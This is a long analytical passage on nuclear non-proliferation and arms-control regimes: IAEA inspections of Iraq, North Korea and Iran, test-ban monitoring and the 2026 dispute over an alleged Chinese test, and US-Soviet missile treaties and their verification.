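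The programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA's inspectors could now go anywhere, read any document and question anyone, but Iraq still tried to deceive them. An IAEA report from that year describes how Iraqi officials removed equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave it in place. Photographs helped the inspectors conclude that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used for its first bombs and then largely abandoned.

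The Council had allowed 45 days for eliminating the programme, but the work took until early 1994. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over many documents on centrifuges and weapon design. Two years later, according to *L'AIEA en Iraq* (Dillon, 2002), the IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of the programme and saw no sign that Iraq had ever produced a weapon.

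Iraq changed course only after a military defeat, under trade sanctions and with inspectors who had almost unlimited access. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, credited the combination of sanctions and inspections.

Iraq got little credit for disarming. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. Baute recalls that people came to believe the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence because nobody in Iraq could check them. After returning in November 2002, the IAEA carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites, and in March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded later that month, and its own search teams found no revived programme either. Washington had several reasons for the war, but Iraq's history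 of lying to inspectors made its denials easy to dismiss. The argument for partial regimes relies on this kind of reputational damage, but in Iraq's case much of it came after the violation had stopped.

### The Additional Protocol

The standard agreement let inspectors check whether a declaration was correct, but gave them much less power to check whether it left anything out. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, addresses that gap. A government that accepts it must report on much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must give inspectors short-notice access to places beyond its declared nuclear sites. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, a technique that had worked well in Iraq. They compare the results with trade records, satellite pictures and intelligence from other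 governments.

The IAEA already had the right to request "special inspections" of undeclared sites. But Kimberly Peh and Soul Park point out in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the agency has very rarely used this right, because the procedure is unclear and the request is politically sensitive. The protocol makes such access more routine, so requesting it no longer implies an accusation.

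The Additional Protocol is a fair example of Robichaud's point that weak first rules can grow stronger after a shock. Its weakness is that governments can choose not to accept it. North Korea never signed it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. A refusal can itself raise suspicion, as Peh and Park note, but it leaves inspectors with roughly the powers they had in the 1980s.

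### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union, under American pressure, had made membership a condition of supplying it with four reactors. Members have 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea's did not enter into force until April 1992. By then the country had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and a plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel.

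In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA and said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors tested the claim with samples from the waste and from the sealed boxes in which technicians handle plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium-241, at a known rate. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the separation happened.

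According to Peh and Park, the samples indicated three operations between 1989 and 1991, and IAEA officials estimated that North Korea had separated 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. The agency was more cautious in public, and a 1993 statement left open whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Two North Korean waste sites probably held the explanation for the discrepancies, and American satellites had photographed attempts to camouflage them. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both, the first such request since the agency had reaffirmed its right to make these inspections. According to a United Nations document, North Korea agreed to keep discussing the discrepancies but would not open the sites.

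North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, partly because China could veto one. A day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it in return for talks with the United States.

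In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its working reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex, but decided that the toll of a war would be too high. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and plutonium plant and eventually dismantle them. In exchange, the United States agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors and, until they were ready, deliveries of fuel oil.

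The freeze lasted eight years. IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon and watched the closed plants, but until the promised power reactors were well advanced, the agreement let them investigate only one other site, an unfinished reactor. North Korea used this gap to begin enriching uranium, the other way to make bomb material. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted doing so, and the oil deliveries stopped. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korean staff began cutting the seals on the plants and disabling the cameras on 22 December, and the government ordered the inspectors out five days later. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

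### Did the treaty work as a detector?

Peh and Park argue that the treaty and the IAEA should be judged on the job they were built to do, which is to make cheating visible so that others can act. By that standard, the regime failed in Iraq before 1991 but succeeded in North Korea, which most people count as the treaty's worst failure. Inspectors in North Korea exposed a false declaration within months. The Security Council based its demands on their finding, so it did not have to rely on any one government's intelligence. The United States then had grounds to negotiate, and the Agreed Framework followed.

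The evidence from 1992 supports them. Satellites could show a hidden waste site, but dating plutonium required inspectors to take samples for laboratory analysis. The delay that followed was valuable too. The smaller of the two unfinished reactors could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. If North Korea had completed it and run it for five of the eight years of the freeze, it could have had material for 25 to 50 warheads. That is a rough estimate of what the regime and the bargain achieved together, and it assumes North Korea would have finished the reactor, which it might have struggled to do.

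Peh and Park's case is weaker after 1994. They accept that the narrow terms of the freeze kept the IAEA from finding the enrichment programme. They also end their study in 2003, on the ground that the dispute over North Korea's withdrawal is political, so they leave out its first nuclear test. Detecting a violation is useful only if governments can respond in time, and they had 13 years between the IAEA's original finding and that test.

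Being caught also gave North Korea something to bargain with. Peh and Park quote the historian Sergey Radchenko, who thinks its leader, Kim Il Sung, wanted to get as much as he could in return for complying. The 1994 deal included reactors, oil and the direct talks with the United States that Kim had sought for years. The deal may have been worthwhile. But a government that expects to be rewarded for stopping has less reason to fear discovery, so the benefit of better monitoring is smaller than it looks.

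Peh and Park are right about what the inspectors did, and their standard is a good one for judging the IAEA. But it is a poor test of a partial regime, which should be judged by whether exposure changes what the violator does. In North Korea, exposure changed the timing and the method. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the country has admitted no inspectors since 2009. The IAEA still follows the programme with satellite images, and in November it told its board that another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant looked complete from the outside. Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, calls the country's nuclear status "absolute".

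### Iran and the agreement of 2015

The IAEA also needed outside help to discover Iran's secret plants. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water site at Arak, and inspectors later confirmed the reports. The IAEA's board took three years to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The first sanctions followed that December. Peh and Park attribute the delay to Iranian obstruction and to politics, since the facts were fairly clear by then.

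Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sanctions. Tighter American and European measures against its oil and banks, along with an offer to lift them, helped bring about the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power stations, while a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium.

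The inspection terms were the strictest that any government had accepted without losing a war. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA also monitored its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. Iran would have needed a second supply chain, from the mine onwards, to cheat in secret. If it refused access to a suspicious site, a joint commission could settle the dispute, and the whole process was limited to 24 days.

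The negotiators also made sure that Russia or China could not veto the return of sanctions. Any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto from any permanent member would defeat that vote and bring the sanctions back.

Iran complied with the deal, shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was within the limits. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a regime can restrain a government tempted to break the rules. Inspectors were likely to catch a breach, the penalty was hard to block, and Iran gained from keeping to the deal. Critics objected that several limits would lapse after ten or 15 years, and nobody knows whether the restraint would have lasted beyond that.

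### The American withdrawal

The United States left the deal in May 2018 while Iran was complying. As Wasil and colleagues recount, President Trump's administration argued that the agreement restricted the nuclear programme too little and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. The United States restored its own sanctions, which also deterred European companies from trading with Iran.

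Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them step by step. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms at that level, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

The sanctions had deterred Iran only as long as it could avoid them by complying. After 2018 it faced most of the penalties for a violation without having committed one, so it had much less to lose by violating the agreement. The UN sanctions remained suspended, however, and the risk of their return may be why Iran moved in steps. Inspectors continued to measure the growing stock, so the problem was not a lack of information.

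Each side has since accused the other of bad faith. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in February 2026 that the withdrawal "dealt a profound blow to trust". The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial, replies that Iran's duty to accept inspections comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not the 2015 deal. The editorial is right about the law, and right that a civilian programme had no plausible need for that much highly enriched uranium. But before 2015 that legal duty had not been enough to make Iran open its programme, and Iran did so only when promised sanctions relief.

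The deal had no penalty for an American breach. Its sanctions could apply only to Iran, and the other parties were unwilling to punish the United States. Any damage to Washington's reputation would have shown in a harder negotiation the next time, which is difficult to separate from the effects of the two governments' other disputes. A partial regime can survive without some of its members, but this one depended on sanctions relief that only the United States could give.

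### Two wars and what inspectors can see now

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach again, this time for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran the next day and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA but had let inspectors back into many undamaged sites by November, according to an IAEA (2025) statement. By then, UN sanctions had returned through the mechanism in the 2015 deal.

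The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear question, but Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026) reports that it collapsed within weeks. Strikes have become less frequent since, and the American navy is blockading Iran's ports. President Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

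The formal procedure moved far more slowly than the air strikes. The IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains, and did so only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility" (*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The UN sanctions were already back in force, so the Council had little left to threaten Iran with.

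*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites and that in the last quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. Now it believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site and does not know what became of the rest. In its report of 13 November, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged plants, but satellites are poor at finding a few hundred kilograms of stored uranium.

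Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not return until the IAEA condemned the attacks. Other officials say that the war must end first. Iran also argues that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. Western governments call this stonewalling, and the argument is certainly convenient for a government with uranium to hide. But the worry has some basis, because an attacker would want an accurate list of what is stored where, and Israel struck a day after the board's finding. Other governments with something to declare will have noticed the timing, even if it was a coincidence.

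Iran was still a party to the treaty in early December 2026, so its safeguards agreement legally obliged it to let inspectors in. A bill to withdraw from the treaty has been before parliament since late March.

### What the violators were willing to pay

| Country | How its secret work came to light | Time until the Security Council imposed sanctions over it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
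| Iraq | Inspections after the 1991 war | None, as a trade embargo was already in force | No programme since the 1990s |
| North Korea | IAEA samples in 1992 | About 14 years, after its first nuclear test | Has nuclear weapons and is expanding enrichment |
| Iran | An opposition group in 2002 | About four years | Still a member, with its enriched uranium unaccounted for |

None of the three governments stopped simply because others learned what it was doing. North Korea had few friends or trading partners to lose, which fits Guzman's view that reputation matters least to isolated states. Iran had more to lose and lost much of it. Araghchi conceded in Doha in December that sanctions had been harmful and costly, but called them "a cost to pay for our sovereignty, for our independence".

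However, a government's willingness to bear penalties can change. Iran's leaders said similar things about sovereignty before 2015 but still accepted strict inspections to get sanctions lifted. North Korea froze its plutonium work when it was offered reactors and a security assurance. Both agreements led to years of restraint, then collapsed in disputes over whether each side was keeping its word. Penalties without an offer achieved much less. North Korea already had the bomb by the time sanctions on it became severe, and the sanctions have not led it to disarm.

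Force has a mixed record. Together with the years of intrusive inspections that followed, it ended Iraq's programme. In Iran it wrecked the plants and left inspectors unable to monitor the programme. Other governments may also have concluded that a half-finished programme is the most dangerous kind to have. The United States has attacked Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which has them. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and let inspectors verify it. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm.

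This reading is too simple, since the United States had already decided against bombing North Korea in 1994, when the North had enough plutonium for a bomb or two at most. North Korean artillery within range of Seoul was enough to deter an attack. But some of Iran's leaders seem to have accepted the simpler reading. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for officials to study leaving the treaty, revise the country's defence doctrine and establish the "necessary deterrence".

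## Nuclear test bans: a norm that held without a treaty in force

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a store of enriched uranium, because it shakes the ground over thousands of kilometres and may leak radioactive gas that winds carry across borders. Test bans therefore show what happens when monitoring is good but the rules have little legal force. One of the two main treaties is in force but allows underground tests. The other bans every nuclear explosion but has been waiting for ratifications since 1996. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have definitely tested a weapon since then, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026).

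### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s, fallout from open-air tests had caused protests in many countries, and the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban. As War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so checking a suspected test would require a visit, which would also give inspectors a chance to spy. The two numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

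In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a limited ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. Underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections, stayed legal.

All three kept to the treaty and moved their testing underground. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, gives the Arms Control Association's total for each country, and the association's yearly figures show how the tests fell on either side of the treaty:

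| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests since | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 1990 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 1991 |
| France | 9 | 201 | 1996 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 1996 |
| India | 0 | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 2017 |

The United States averaged about 18 nuclear tests a year up to 1963 and about 24 a year from 1964 until it stopped testing. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which benefited public health, but it did not slow weapons development. Its members gave up little because they could test underground instead.

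France and China refused to sign and conducted dozens more atmospheric tests. France moved its testing underground after 1974, following protests across the Pacific and a case that Australia and New Zealand brought at the International Court of Justice. China did the same after 1980. Both countries thus came to follow the treaty's standard without having accepted it, although, like the signatories, they could still test underground.

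### A treaty that needs 44 ratifications

Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began work on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1994. The conference decides by consensus, so India's objection ended the talks without agreement in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons.

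The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. All the signatories share this "Zero-Yield" understanding, according to a group of senior advisers quoted by the CTBTO (2019), the organisation in Vienna preparing to carry out the treaty. The negotiators agreed that the ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows by itself. Countries may still conduct subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting such a reaction.

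The treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 listed countries, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it is not one of the 44.

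The rule lets any of the 44, which include nearly all the countries that matter, block the test-ban treaty from taking effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, needed ratification only by its three sponsors and any 40 other countries, so it could take effect with many countries still outside and add them later. The US Senate voted against ratifying the test-ban treaty in 1999, partly because critics doubted that anyone could detect small tests, and no president has asked it to vote again. Rusten notes that signatories still have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's purpose.

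### How the network detects a test

Although the treaty is not in force, its monitoring system is already working. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of stations at the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it picks up | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
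| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some sites, gases | 80 | 73 |

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts locate an event from the times its waves reached different stations. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Analysts cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one by seismic data alone, so they need radioactive evidence, usually forms of the gas xenon that have leaked through the rock. The CTBTO gives its data and analysis to member governments, which decide for themselves whether someone has tested a weapon.

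The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world, roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a February statement by the CTBTO (2026). Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. But a country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. In an American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, a cavity weakened the seismic signal about 70 times. At that rate, a 1,000-tonne explosion would look like one of about 14 tonnes. The tester needs suitable rock, though, and has to dig the cavity without attracting attention.

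The treaty allows on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve. The council will not exist until the treaty enters into force, so for now nobody can order an inspection.

### Ten tests in thirty years

India tested twice in May 1998, and Pakistan twice later that month. Both countries announced their tests, so detection hardly mattered. The treaty's monitoring network was still under construction, but its seismic stations recorded the first Indian test clearly. They did not detect the second, two days later, which India said had involved two devices with yields well under 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

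North Korea has tested six times, and the network detected every test. For the first, in October 2006, member governments had an estimate of the time, place and size within two hours, even though the explosion was small and the network incomplete. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected radioactive xenon. In 2013 the first estimate took little more than an hour and reached governments before North Korea's announcement, but the radioactive evidence took 55 days. After the 2009 test, the stations found no radioactive evidence. Seismic detection is therefore fast and dependable for tests of this size, but proof that an explosion was nuclear can take weeks and may not come at all.

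The penalties varied much more than the monitoring. American law required sanctions against India and Pakistan, and Japan cut back its aid. The Security Council condemned both countries but imposed no sanctions, and the United States lifted most of its own in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rules. The UN imposed new sanctions on North Korea after each of its tests.

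No country has openly tested since 3 September 2017. Lendon reports that in January 2026 this became the longest interval without a nuclear explosion since the first one in 1945. It has now passed nine years.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the monitoring network. That is a good record for explosions above the detection threshold, but weaker evidence about smaller ones, because an undetected test would not appear in the record.

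### Threats to resume, and a disputed explosion

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023. Its officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did, so the withdrawal changed its legal position but not its conduct.

The more serious challenge came from Washington on 29 October 2025, when President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not include nuclear explosions, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). President Putin nevertheless told his military to draw up options for testing. At the United Nations, the United States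 voted for the first time against the yearly resolution supporting the treaty. The vote was 168 to one, according to Rusten, with Russia and China in favour.

The dispute then turned to very small tests. The United States had previously accused Russia of conducting them and raised questions about China. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) reproduces his speech, in which he also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. DiNanno said Trump's phrase "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their own moratoria. China called the accusation an outright lie.

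The CTBTO said its network had detected nothing on that date that looked like a nuclear test. Eleven days after the speech, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, claimed that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nor test site (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). He said the signal did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast. In reply, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below its threshold and that seismic data alone could not establish the cause. Rusten adds that they took place more than 100 kilometres from the edge of the test site.

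*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network to detect, one that its analysts missed, or no explosion at all. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that no other government had confirmed the American claim by mid-February, though it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts. The claim may be right, but the public evidence does not establish it. Inspectors at the site could look for leaked gas or a fresh cavity. Moscow and Washington could not agree on that kind of access in 1963.

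Yeaw also said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests of its own, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). On 30 September 2026, however, the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, announced an underground explosion in Nevada that used only chemical explosives. The blast took place in a cavity about 300 metres down and imitated a decoupled test, so that scientists could learn to recognise one. Washington has still not said clearly whether it will resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

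Russia's position had not changed by November. Its envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their moratoria and said Russia would respond in proportion if any of them tested. But he thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). The declaration from the Shenzhen summit later that month promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

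### Who held back, and why

The best explanation for American and Russian restraint is that the two countries no longer needed tests. They had carried out more than 1,700 between them, and both now check their warheads with computer simulations and subcritical experiments. Rusten notes that American defence and energy secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical need to resume testing. Both governments also stopped testing before the 1996 treaty existed. Protests in Kazakhstan helped to close the Soviet Union's Semipalatinsk site, and the US Congress forced a pause in 1992.

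States also benefit when others do not test. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025, Defense News) said that renewed American tests would prompt other countries to follow and give them a chance to catch up. This gives Washington a reason for restraint that does not depend on its reputation, and Russia's repeated promise to match any American test strengthens it. Monitoring helps because each side can be confident that the other has not resumed large tests, and so has less reason to resume first.

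China is a better test of the regime. It kept testing during the negotiations and stopped in July 1996, weeks before the treaty opened for signature, which suggests that the treaty influenced the decision. By then it had carried out only 45 tests, fewer than a twentieth of the American total, and it has since begun a rapid expansion of its arsenal. Rusten argues that China would gain more than either rival from a return to testing but is extremely unlikely to go first. The selection effect does not easily explain why a country with more to learn has held back for 30 years. China's reputation probably mattered, but so did the prospect that the United States and Russia would use a Chinese test to justify their own.

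If the American accusation is true, China has been cheating, but the ban has still affected how it tests. DiNanno himself said that China hid the explosion because it knew that such tests broke its commitments. A government that hides a test expects to lose something if others find out. Designers also learn less from an explosion small enough to hide than from a full-scale one.

India never signed the test ban treaty, but it declared a moratorium after its 1998 tests and has kept it, even though it had some reason to resume testing. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had performed well below the official claim and that India needed to test again. The government disagreed. By then India had regained access to foreign reactors and uranium, and American law would allow Washington to end nuclear cooperation if India tested. India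 therefore risked losing specific trade, so its restraint can't be credited to stigma alone. Pakistan has said that it will not be the first in the region to resume testing.

Neither certain detection nor sanctions stopped North Korea's tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told AP that if a country tested a weapon, "it will be known to all". North Korea wanted others to know and announced its tests itself. In his February speech, DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that what matters after a violation is whether the consequences leave the violator better off. North Korea evidently expected to be better off. In 2018, during talks with the United States, it promised to suspend testing, but by then it had set off a device with a yield of more than 100,000 tonnes of TNT and may have learned most of what it needed.

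## American and Russian limits on missiles and warheads, 1972 to 2026

Beginning in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of agreements limiting the missiles and warheads they aimed at each other. The last one expired in February 2026.

The regime was partial because it had only two members. Britain, France, China and the other nuclear states never joined, and no outside body could punish a breach. If one side cheated, the other could complain in a joint commission, build up its own forces or leave. The missing members mattered little at first because, as the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes, China and the others kept forces too small to upset the limits.

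| Agreement | In force | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, resident inspectors, short-notice visits | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
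| START | 1994–2009 | Long-range launchers and warheads | Satellites, data exchange, notifications, inspections | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | The same, at lower levels | The same, until 2020–2023 | Expired |

### What satellites could check

The United States proposed freezing both sides' nuclear missiles and bombers in 1964, but the talks failed. By 1972 both governments had good spy satellites. That year the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers, with 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Satellites could count missile silos without anyone visiting, because silos are large holes in the ground that take many months to build. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

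The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, and satellite images could not show how many each missile carried. Both countries put several warheads on many of their missiles, and by 1990 each had more than 10,000 long-range warheads, far more than in 1972.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, restricted defences. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would want to build more missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage together.

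### Why arms control is rare

Rivals who arm at the same pace end up poorer and no safer, yet they seldom agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can always prove that it is complying by opening its territory to inspectors. But inspectors who can confirm that a base has no banned missiles will also see its defences, other weapons and weak points.

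In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a discount for later gains, the first state will keep a deal only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the effort. S is what the two states save by not racing, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if the effort is discovered.

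Suppose S is 20, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 0.1. The right side is 8, so the deal holds if τ is at least one third. If the state could arm more quickly, with λ at 0.2, the right side would be 18 and τ would have to be at least 0.875. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Openness also has a limit. Beyond some point, the watching state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. The other state expects this and refuses to open up that far. With a limit of 0.6, a deal would be possible in the first example and impossible in the second.

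Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could tell whether they had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq in the 1990s, where inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service while the CIA was trying to help overthrow him.

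One weakness of the theory is that the main evidence for how dangerous an inspection would be comes from governments' own judgements, and a government that wants a deal has reason to judge the danger mild. But the theory explains a good deal about how the two superpowers designed their inspections.

### Resident inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 covered missiles that trucks could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors see stealth technology and weapons factories.

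From 1986 the United States proposed narrower rules, under which each side would permanently monitor only one of the other's factories. The Soviet leadership had also come to suspect that its generals were resisting inspections to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides knew that the narrower rules would leave room for some cheating.

Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the gates of a plant that made Pershing II missiles. They checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, according to *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012). American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had made its SS-20 missiles. A machine called CargoScan was supposed to scan every railcar that carried a missile out of the plant. The machine was late, and Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents used the delay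 to argue that nobody could verify the INF Treaty, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

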